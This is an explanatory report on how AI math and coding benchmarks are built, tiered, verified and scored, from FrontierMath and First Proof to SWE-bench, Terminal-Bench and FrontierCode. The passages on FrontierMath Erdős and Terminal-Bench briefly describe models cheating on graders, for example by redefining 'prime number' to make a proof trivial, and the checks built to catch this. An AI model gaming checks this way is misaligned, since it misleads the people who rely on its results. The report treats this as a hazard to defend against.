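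Epoch also asks problem authors to read models' solutions. Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, said the solutions to two of his Tier 4 problems were valid but used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. The number theorist Ken Ono was mostly positive about a solution to his problem, though he found the explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. The topologist Joel Hass responded to a correct answer by proposing a harder version of his problem, which GPT-5.2 Pro also solved.

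These reviews are good evidence that the models were doing real mathematics, but they cover only a few problems.

### Contest ratings and repair times in programming

Programming contests produce difficulty ratings as a by-product. Codeforces, a website that runs such contests, gives every contestant a rating and works out a rating for each problem from who solved it. A contestant with rating *r* solves a problem with rating *d* with a probability of about

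$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(d-r)/400}}$$

A contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own. A very good contestant, rated 2,000, has about a 0.3% chance of solving a problem rated 3,000 during a contest.

LiveCodeBench Pro, released in June 2025, uses these ratings to sort problems from Codeforces and other competitions. Problems rated up to 2,000 are easy, those above 2,000 and up to 3,000 are medium, and those above 3,000 are hard. At launch, the best model, o4-mini-high, solved 83% of the easy problems, 53% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, with a single attempt at each and no tools. Models did better on problems that rely on known techniques than on those that need a clever observation or careful analysis of many cases. Two problems with the same rating can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

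Models have improved quickly since then. Google reported a rating of 2,439 on LiveCodeBench Pro for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and 2,887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. By the formula above, a model rated 2,887 has about a one in three chance of solving a problem rated 3,000, which is at the edge of the tier where every model had scored zero.

Bug reports have no contest ratings, so SWE-bench Verified uses estimated repair times to measure difficulty. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review items from the original SWE-bench and published 500 of them in August 2024. The developers estimated how long each repair would take an experienced engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, but nobody timed actual repairs to check the estimates. They thought that about 39% of the 500 repairs would take less than 15 minutes and that most of the rest would take less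 than an hour. They expected only 45 to take longer, including three that would take more than four hours.

GPT-4o solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified when the benchmark came out, and leading models were solving about 80% by the end of 2025. OpenAI later abandoned the benchmark after an audit. The coding results that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 include neither SWE-bench Verified nor LiveCodeBench Pro.

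### Reporting only the hardest tier

When models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, a tester can report only the hardest tier. This gives scores room to rise, but they are less precise because they rest on fewer problems. On FrontierMath, Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on 290 problems from Tiers 1–3, with a standard error of 3 points, and 19% on 48 problems from Tier 4, with a standard error of 6 points.

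With so few items, a ranking can depend on a single problem. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro led Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on Tier 4 by one problem, a difference that Epoch AI noted was not statistically significant. Epoch ran GPT-5 Pro twice, and it solved a different set of six problems each time. Rankings are even less reliable for the longest repairs in SWE-bench Verified, because there are only three of them. In a single run, a model can score only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

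The hardest tier is also of little use for comparing weaker models. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that in July 2025 most leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, scored zero on Tier 4.

Tiers based on human judgment may not match what models find difficult. OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath and solved more than 28% of Tier 3, which suggests that Tier 3 was barely harder for it than the rest of the set. In Epoch's own test, however, o3-mini at medium effort did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. When Epoch pooled the results of many models in October 2025, success rates fell from each tier to the next, as expected. The tiers therefore seem to put problems in roughly the right order on average, but they overlap a lot in difficulty. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of Tier 4 but failed half of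 Tiers 1–3, though faulty problems probably caused some of those failures.

The overlap exists partly because obscure background knowledge makes a problem hard for people but often not for models, which are trained on much of the literature. One of the mathematicians who read o3-mini-high's reasoning traces suggested that an olympiad problem for 13-year-olds that needs a new idea might be harder for AI than an advanced calculation about curves over finite fields.

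Tools also change which problems are hard. In Epoch's pooled results, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved. It was the only one that could search the web, and some FrontierMath problems depend on adapting little-known results. A tier of such problems might be very hard for a model without web search but only moderately hard for the same model with it.

### Choosing problems because a model fails them

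Epoch used model failure as well as expert judgment to build Tier 4. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that authors could earn $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve. Progress was slow, so in May 2025 Epoch brought thirty mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend. They competed in groups of six and found ten problems that they could solve and the model could not.

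Epoch AI's invitation asked each participant to bring a problem based on a technique from their own research. Participants would then work with colleagues in nearby fields to make their problems more resistant to the strategies that AI systems were using. Judges would give an award for the best problem, based on its originality, the depth of its solution and how long they expected it to resist AI.

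Keeping only the problems that a model fails is an efficient way to find hard ones, but it biases comparisons between that model and others. Suppose models A and B each solve 50 of 100 candidate problems, including 30 that both solve. If a builder keeps only the 50 problems that A fails, A will score 0% and B, which solves 20 of them, will score 40%, even though the two models did equally well on the original 100.

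The bias is smaller when models can solve mostly the same problems. If A and B had 45 solvable problems in common instead of 30, B would score only 10% on the filtered set. Epoch's pooled results suggest that the overlap is large in practice. Epoch divided its runs into six groups, mostly by model, and found that 140 of the 165 problems solved at least once were solved in two or more groups. However, models from the same developer may have particularly similar strengths. In that case, a filter based on o4-mini would count against OpenAI's later models more than against its competitors' models.

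Chance also reduces the bias. If A has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any run, it will fail about half of them in the trial and then solve about half of those the next time, because the filter selected problems that A happened to fail rather than harder ones. This may help explain why o4-mini, the model that the problem writers were trying to defeat, had the highest score when Tier 4 came out. The final test may also have used different settings from the trials.

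Filtering also distorts the apparent rate of progress. Benchmark builders deliberately push the first scores towards zero, so a low score at launch is weak evidence of how far models are from doing research. Comparisons with people are similarly flawed, because the builders keep problems that they can solve and the model cannot.

The filter can also raise the share of faulty problems, because a model that gives the right answer will fail if the answer on file is wrong. If 10 of 100 candidate problems have wrong answers on file and the model solves half of the other 90, the builder keeps 55 problems, and the faulty share rises from 10% to 18%. But this does not seem to have made Tier 4 worse than the rest of FrontierMath. In 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 (38%) and 128 of the 300 in Tiers 1–3 (43%).

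Builders can reduce the bias by filtering with several models from different developers and by keeping some unfiltered problems. They should also say which models they used, so readers know which scores to distrust.

### Tier 4 from launch to saturation

When Tier 4 came out on 11 July 2025, models had solved only three of its problems, by relying on assumptions that were correct but not fully justified. Models took fourteen months to solve all the problems, although Epoch had suggested on its page of sample problems that some might resist AI for decades.

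| Date | Model | Score | Version | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | old | Epoch AI, reported by Wolf |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | old | Epoch AI |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | old | Epoch AI |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | old | Epoch AI |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | old | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | corrected | listed by OpenAI |
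| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | corrected | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | corrected | listed by OpenAI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected | OpenAI |

Part of this rise comes from changes to the test. In November 2025, Epoch raised the token limit tenfold because models were increasingly reaching it. The corrections to faulty problems probably mattered more. If none of the 19 faulty problems could be solved as originally written, a perfect model would have scored only about 62% on the original set of 50, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% may have been a much better result than it looked.

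The number of problems that at least one model had solved rose from three at launch to nine in October 2025 and 17 in January 2026. By September 2026, henry reports, models had collectively solved every problem in the corrected set. GPT-6 Astra solved the last one, though it missed a problem in the run in which it scored 97.6%.

Pantone wrote that last problem. He had found unintended shortcuts in models' earlier solutions to his problems, but this time he said the model's approach was quite close to his own. This is only one problem, though it suggests that Astra's success on Tier 4 did not come only from shortcuts.

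There may be no simple way to add a Tier 5. In May 2026, Greg Burnham of Epoch argued that new reasoning benchmarks could no longer use problems that are text-only, quick to complete, easy to grade and done better by human experts than by AI, all at once (listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*). One of Epoch's answers is to use problems that no human has solved. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Bloom picked 68 of these from a list of 652 for their mathematical interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68.

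## Testing mathematics with unsolved problems and written proofs

Once models can solve nearly every problem with a known, checkable answer, testers can turn to unsolved problems or ask for full proofs instead of final answers. They then can't grade the work by comparing it with a known answer. Instead, they can write a program that tests each proposed solution, require proofs in a language that a computer can check, or ask mathematicians to read the work. Three benchmarks from 2026 each use one of these methods.

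### Easy to check, hard to find

Epoch AI released *FrontierMath: Open Problems* in January 2026 with 14 problems. Each problem asks for a concrete mathematical object or an algorithm, and Epoch writes a program, called a verifier, that tests whether a submission has the required properties.

One of the 14 was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose Galois group is the group M23. A polynomial's Galois group is the set of ways to rearrange its roots that preserve every algebraic relation between them. For example, the roots of x³ − 3x + 1 are about 1.53, 0.35 and −1.88. Squaring any of them and subtracting 2 gives the next one, so the roots form a cycle. Only three of the six ways to rearrange the roots preserve this cycle, so the Galois group has three members. Most polynomials have no special relations between their roots, so every rearrangement is allowed. With 23 roots there are about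 2.6 × 10²² rearrangements, but M23 contains only 10,200,960 of them.

Checking a candidate is much easier than finding one. A quick test is to replace the coefficients with their remainders after division by a prime number and factor the result. For all but a few primes, the degrees of the factors match the cycle lengths of some rearrangement in the group. Any rearrangement in M23 made up only of swaps exchanges eight pairs of roots and leaves seven alone. If the candidate splits into one quadratic factor and 21 linear ones for one of these primes, which would mean a single swap, its group cannot be M23. Algebra software such as Magma can do the complete check.

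According to Epoch AI's problem page, *Inverse Galois*, five to ten mathematicians had seriously attempted this problem, and an expert might need 3 to 12 months to solve it. In August 2026, Huang, Jackson and colleagues (2026) published a solution in *The Mathieu Group M23 Is a Galois Group over Q*. The largest coefficient in their polynomial has 14 digits, and Epoch had allowed up to 99. They narrowed the search to seven curves and computed them numerically with existing software. One gave a polynomial with rational coefficients, and they have no conceptual explanation for why. Their intermediate approximations were not rigorous, but the final check doesn't depend on how they found the polynomial.

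Most open problems don't fit this format because they ask for a proof of a general statement. Epoch AI sometimes works around this by asking for an algorithm and running it on numbers too large for a brute-force search. If the algorithm succeeds, that is strong evidence of a general solution, but not a proof. A verifier program also cannot confirm that no suitable object exists. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept, so even a perfect mathematician might solve only 60% of the set.

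### Ranking problems and discounting solutions

Epoch's editorial board of three mathematicians helped sort the problems into four tiers by the significance of a solution:

- **Moderately Interesting:** the problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it.
- **Solid Result:** a strong researcher would be happy with it as a typical piece of work, but few people outside the subfield would notice.
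- **Major Advance:** a typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note. The M23 problem is in this tier.
- **Breakthrough:** a typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it.

Epoch removes a problem once someone solves it, because later models could look up the solution. It therefore publishes no percentage scores, and a model released next year will be tested on different problems from one released today. The benchmark can show that AI has solved a Major Advance, but researchers cannot use it to rank models released months apart.

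Anyone can buy access to the verifiers on the same terms, and the proceeds fund new problems. Buyers must tell Epoch AI and the problem's contributor if they solve a problem. As of September 2026, Epoch listed OpenAI as the only buyer. This gives OpenAI a practical advantage, since it can test candidate solutions itself while everyone else has to email theirs to Epoch.

At launch, Epoch published five reasons why it might later discount an AI solution, to avoid accusations of moving the goalposts:

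- People may have supplied the main ideas.
- A little-known earlier result may have done most of the work.
- A company may have run a huge search that needed little insight.
- The verifier may have accepted less than the mathematician intended.
- AI may be unusually good at the kind of problem that programs can check.

Huang and colleagues solved the M23 problem in August, using Claude and ChatGPT models to search the literature, write code and devise computational strategies. One of the researchers said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. Epoch marked the problem as solved by humans. The next day, it provisionally credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Three people and Claude had found the matrix together. In September, Epoch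 added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and relabeled several problems.

When Epoch expanded the set to 50 problems in July, it also removed two because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One was a knot theory problem from the Breakthrough tier.

In March, Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced that AI had solved a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 and had tried several times to prove without success. Brian had placed the problem in the lowest tier, and in July Epoch removed it as not notable enough. Epoch had not listed the risk that a problem might be overrated.

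### Erdős problems in Lean

FrontierMath Erdős, released in September 2026, covers general statements as well as concrete objects. Its problems come from the many hundreds posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Adamczewski and Bloom write that these problems vary enormously in difficulty and that AI had solved many obscure ones with routine techniques. Bloom therefore chose 68 problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, a selection he calls personal and subjective. Seven of the 68 concern a single topic, Sidon sets.

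To solve a problem, a model must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. A false conjecture is still a fair test because a disproof also counts, whereas false conjectures in Open Problems are often not fair tests.

Models could try to cheat, for instance by redefining "prime number" so that a conjecture about primes becomes trivial. A separate program, Comparator, therefore compiles each submission in isolation. It checks that the statement and all its definitions match the trusted version, rejects any extra assumptions and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

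Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what Erdős meant. Fifty of the statements came from a library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Scores also depend on how the problems are split into conjectures. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each, so a proof that the answer is 5 would settle all three.

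Models get one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. They have no internet access, but they can use mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, at a cost of $218 and $247. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none.

### Why the score is 3% and not 7%

Epoch also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets or a different harness. Across all of them it solved five of the 68.

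| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved five of the 68 problems (7%) when its extra attempts are included, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) keeps its score at 3%. Counting those attempts would make the comparison unfair, because the other four models had one attempt per problem at a fixed budget. Astra's attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved.

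Epoch applied the limit strictly to Problem 1, which dates from 1931. Astra solved it during the benchmark run, but OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software metered the spending at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. At Astra's actual prices the solution cost $405, so Epoch did not count it. This correction is reasonable but imperfect, because the budget display showed that Astra still had money left, and Astra might have worked differently if the display had been accurate.

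The 3% probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean. An OpenAI model's proof settling Erdős's unit distance problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the written proof cites a deep theorem that was missing from Lean's library and had to be derived from scratch. A proof like that would be very hard to complete for $300. The two problems that Astra solved within the limit both have elementary proofs, as one would expect if the Lean requirement excludes arguments that rely on advanced theory, but they may also have been the easiest problems.

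According to the Epoch AI results page, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, and many of the solutions came from a large OpenAI release that month. Astra's score is still 3% because these solutions came from outside the benchmark run. Published proofs may enter the training data of later models, and Epoch plans to compare those models only on problems that were still open when their training data ended.

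### Proofs for mathematicians to read

First Proof asks for proofs in ordinary mathematical writing. Its first round was informal and ungraded. According to an account from the Harvard Mathematics Department, some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check, and the organisers could not always tell how much of the work AI had done alone. The organisers now run the AI systems themselves and recruit referees.

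For First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), mathematicians submitted problems from their own research that they had already solved, with unpublished proofs of at most 12 pages. Each problem therefore has a known solution that a model cannot have read. The organisers chose ten problems and tested five systems in early October, giving each system 24 hours and one attempt per problem, with no human help. About thirty experts graded the anonymised proofs, giving separate marks for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work.

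*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the official counts. Marks ranged from −1 to 1, and a proof needed at least 0.5 to count as correct.

| System | Main models | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra with models from Anthropic and Google | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | used alone | 7 |
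| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with 5 declined |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Negative marks were new in this batch. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a wrong proof could lose marks, while a blank or an admittedly partial solution scored zero for correctness. This penalises systems for wasting a referee's time. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof raises the expected score only when it is more likely right than wrong. Three of the five proofs Siege submitted were correct. Astra had a higher success rate even though it answered every problem.

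An elaborate harness does not guarantee a better score. MerLean had access to Astra but got three fewer problems right than Astra alone. ProofCouncil did better than Astra but cost about 52 times as much. Humanize cost about $2,000, slightly more than ProofCouncil, and got no problems right.

A correct proof can still be poorly cited or poorly explained. First Proof reports that referees found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average marks for exposition. Lean and Epoch's verifiers cannot detect these weaknesses.

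First Proof also reports that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each answered two more problems correctly than in the second batch, which implies earlier scores of 7 and 5. But *ProofCouncil* (2026), the paper on that harness, gives second-batch scores of 6 and 4, based on the referees' recommendations. Those recommendations also depended on exposition and citations, which may explain the difference. Both the problems and the marking changed between batches, so the gain of two is weak evidence of progress.

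Using AI to grade the proofs would save referees' time, but the results would differ from expert validation, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. They ran their own harness, Ansatz, on the second batch and recorded a pass on all ten problems. An AI verifier had accepted full proofs for nine of them, and the tenth pass was for a partial result.

### What each design is good for

| | Open Problems | Erdős | First Proof, third batch |
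|---|---|---|---|
| Curation | mathematicians propose problems; editors review them | one expert picks 68 from 652 | mathematicians submit solved, unpublished problems; organisers pick ten |
| Verification | a custom program for each problem | Lean and Comparator | expert referees |
| Limits in the standard test | four runs per problem, one million output tokens each | one attempt, $300 and 72 hours | one attempt, 24 hours per system |
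| Comparability | no percentage score; solved problems drop out | same problems and budget for every model | same problems for five systems, but very different spending |

Erdős is the best of the three for comparing models, at least until too many solutions are public. Grading it is also cheap, but running one model's attempts can cost about $20,000. First Proof is the best test of whether AI can write mathematics that other people can use, but it has only ten problems, and referees have to review each new system's proofs from scratch. Open Problems is most useful for recognising a major result, because mathematicians rated each problem's significance before anyone knew the solution.

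### Why announced solutions don't give a success rate

AI companies also announce solutions to open problems outside any benchmark. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade, and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a lecture by Terence Tao, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". If OpenAI tried 20 problems, its success rate was 50% and each solution cost up to $4,000 once failed attempts are included; if it tried 2,000, the rate was 0.5% and the cost was up to $400,000.

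OpenAI did disclose how many problems its model attempted for the October release. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports about 4,000 research problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count results on 372 of them, or about 9%. Only 63% of the 372 were full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems attempted, and 42% came with complete Lean proofs, which is about 4%. All three are legitimate success rates, so anyone who quotes one has to say what counted as a success.

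Failed attempts also add to the cost of each result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost per result about elevenfold. Astra's two Erdős solutions cost less than $250 each, but at $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate, the expected cost of a solution is about $10,000.

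Even a complete count is hard to interpret without knowing how the problems were chosen. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri et al., 2026) reports that an agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, close to Astra's 3%. But the set was whatever contributors had already written in Lean, including variants and parts of problems. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine resolved statements came from seven problems, four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved.

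Epoch AI hopes that Open Problems can also provide a rough denominator for counting AI's successes, since it fixes a list of significant problems before anyone has solved them. But Epoch stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website in June 2026, and buyers of the verifiers only have to report their successes, so readers can see how many of the listed problems AI has solved but not how many attempts it took.

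## What different coding benchmarks measure

A grader can check a program by running it, which makes programming easier to test than research mathematics. But running a program shows only how it behaves on the inputs tried. A software team also cares whether a change is complete, fits the rest of the code, and will make sense to whoever edits it next. Contest problems, such as those in LiveCodeBench Pro, test almost none of these qualities because each program is small and nobody has to maintain it.

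Other coding benchmarks cover more. They differ mainly in where their tasks come from, how fully the prompt specifies them, how large a code change they require, what the grader checks, and whether a solution is public.

| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Specification | Size of change | What the grader checks | Public solution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Old bug reports from Python projects | The original report | Usually under an hour's work | The project's own tests | Yes |
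| SWE-bench Pro | Past feature changes in 41 projects | Long and detailed | Larger than in Verified | The project's own tests | Yes, for the public projects |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Proposals from contributors in several fields | Nearly complete | Varies; models get up to eight hours | Tests written for the task | Version 4.0 dropped two tasks with public solutions |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Maintainers' work on their own projects | Short; the model infers the rest | Larger than in version 1.1 | Tests, scope and code quality | Tasks are private, but some related fixes are public |
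| MirrorCode | Existing open-source programs | Complete: the model can run the original | A whole program | Exact match with the original's output | The original source code usually is |
| DeepSWE | Written for the benchmark | The required behaviour | A large change to an existing project | Tests of behaviour | Yes, in the benchmark's own files |

### Repairing existing projects

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where people report bugs and request features by opening "issues". To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a "pull request", a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses these records to create its benchmark items.

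One benchmark item comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django's pattern for valid usernames ended in `$`, which in Python matches at the end of a text but also just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended with a line break. The fix changed two lines of code, replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how a SWE-bench Verified item works. The builders took a resolved issue from one of 12 Python projects, along with the pull request that fixed it. The programmer's change became the reference solution, called the gold patch, and two sets of tests became the grader. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. For Django, such a test could check that a username ending in a line break produces an error. Regression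 tests pass both before and after the fix, and they catch changes that break something else. For example, one could check that Django still accepts ordinary usernames.

The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. Its change counts as correct only if every test in both sets passes.

This method takes little work because the project's contributors have already written the problem, the solution and the tests. However, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that contributors write their tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers. A test may call a new function by the name its author chose, even though the issue never mentions that name. A model that fixes the bug without using that name will then fail the test.

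In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove flawed problems from SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three working independently on each. They looked for tests that rejected correct fixes, ambiguous issue descriptions, and tests whose results depended on the computer's setup. The resulting benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 problems, or 29% of those reviewed.

The filter was meant to ensure that a model would fail a task only if its solution was wrong, but a later audit found that many flaws remained. The filter also removed many vague requests, which are a normal part of a programmer's job. SWE-bench Verified therefore measures how well a model fixes bugs that someone has described fairly clearly.

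Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to be harder and more resistant to contamination. They collected 1,865 problems from 41 projects, some private and commercial and others with "copyleft" licences. These licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms, which may deter companies from training on the code. The public set contains 731 problems from 11 of the projects.

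SWE-bench Pro's tasks are longer than those in SWE-bench Verified and come from feature changes, but they are graded the same way, so Pro also has the problem of tests written for one particular solution. Scores on its public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had recommended Pro as a replacement for Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken.

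### Fully specified work in a terminal

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work. The model works on each task by typing commands into a terminal, a window for controlling a computer, on a machine set up for that task. According to *Terminal-Bench* (2026), each version 2.0 task has its own environment, a human-written solution and a set of tests. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks in software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media. Models have to produce files such as database snapshots, formal proofs and music scores.

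Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, quotes part of one Terminal-Bench prompt. The model has to build a replacement for VF2++, an algorithm in the Python graph library NetworkX, that gives the same answers at least 5,000 times faster. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them. VF2++ tests whether two graphs are isomorphic, meaning that relabelling the nodes of one produces the other.

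The prompt gives the exact version of NetworkX to match and lists the features the model can leave out. It includes a reminder that Python treats `1` and `True` as equal, so the replacement must do the same. It also explains the grading. One set of tests compares the replacement's answers with those of NetworkX on many kinds of graph, including empty graphs and graphs in which a node links to itself. Another set times both on pairs of random graphs with 300 nodes. Each node has exactly five links, so counting links doesn't show which nodes match.

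The speed requirement applies to the geometric mean of the speedups, which limits the effect of a single very large gain. For example, speedups of 1,000 and 25,000 have an ordinary average of 13,000 but a geometric mean of 5,000, which is just enough to pass.

Cognition is right that the model has little to infer about what the user wants, but its claim that the task fully specifies the approach and style is overstated. The prompt describes the result in detail but leaves the model to find a method that is 5,000 times faster. The two sets of tests also cover only answers and speed, so a model could pass with code that nobody else can understand.

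Terminal-Bench checks each proposed task by having leading models attempt it, running the reference solution, and letting an agent try to cheat. Experts also compare the instructions with the tests to find requirements that appear in only one of them. This addresses the main weakness of SWE-bench, but it takes far more work per task.

The Terminal-Bench team changes the benchmark's tasks often. Snorkel AI, one of the project's sponsors, lists five versions between May 2025 and August 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, which had new, harder tasks. In version 4.0, the team removed eight tasks, including two that all the latest models solved every time, and fixed 19 others.

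Readers can now tell from the version numbers which scores are still comparable. If the first number changes, testers must run the models again. If only the second changes, they can regrade saved work with the new tests, and if only the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

### Code that a maintainer would merge

FrontierCode measures whether a project's maintainers would merge a model's change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, which Cognition released in June 2026 with 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task.

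The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. The model also receives the project's general rules for testing and style, and has to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

One task is to add a function called `LOG_WARNING()` that prints warnings from a C++ program, and to make every existing warning use it. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function only for the first line and sent the other lines directly to the program's error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there.

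The maintainer had made correct handling of these messages a blocking criterion, meaning one that would stop a merge. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. A solution that passes them all gets a weighted score that also depends on non-blocking criteria, such as readability. For example, a solution that misses only one non-blocking criterion, worth 10% of the weight, scores 90%.

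That is stricter than ordinary practice. A maintainer who saw Opus's change would probably leave a comment, and the contributor could fix the problem in a few minutes. FrontierCode therefore measures whether a change is ready to merge on the first attempt, which matters most to people who want a model to work unsupervised.

Besides using ordinary tests, Lu and colleagues grade solutions in several less common ways. They run the model's own tests on the original, broken code. These tests should fail, because a test that passes there has not detected the bug. They also limit which files the model may change and by how much. A language model adapts the reference tests to the names in the solution, so that a good solution isn't rejected because of a function's name. Another language model judges code quality against written instructions.

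Each of these methods could introduce new errors, so the maintainers also test their grading. Each maintainer writes a deliberately bad solution that might pass and a valid but unusual one that might fail. Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower rate of false positives, meaning wrong solutions that pass, than on SWE-bench Pro. Elsewhere they give the same figure for all grading errors and for a comparison with "other leading benchmarks", so it is unclear exactly what they measured.

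Lu and colleagues also report scores for harder subsets. In June, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

### How FrontierCode 2.0 widened the gaps

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, with 43% more blocking criteria and tasks from 55% more projects. It added security patches and performance improvements. On average, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1.

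Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, which Cognition defines as meeting unstated requirements that a model could reasonably infer. For example, if a prompt describes a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a similar part nearby, a thorough programmer would fix both.

Cognition published scores for eight models on both versions, each at its best reasoning effort.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
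|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

All eight scores fell from version 1.1 to version 2.0, but the top two fell much less than the other six. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from 10.4 points to 27.8, although neither model had changed. Opus scored about 1.2 times as high as Kimi on version 1.1 and about 2.6 times as high on version 2.0.

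The extra blocking criteria could explain part of this. Suppose one model meets each blocking criterion 95% of the time and another 90% of the time, independently. With seven criteria per task, they pass 70% and 48% of tasks. With ten criteria, which is 43% more, they pass 60% and 35%. The stronger model's pass rate rises from about 1.5 to about 1.7 times the weaker model's.

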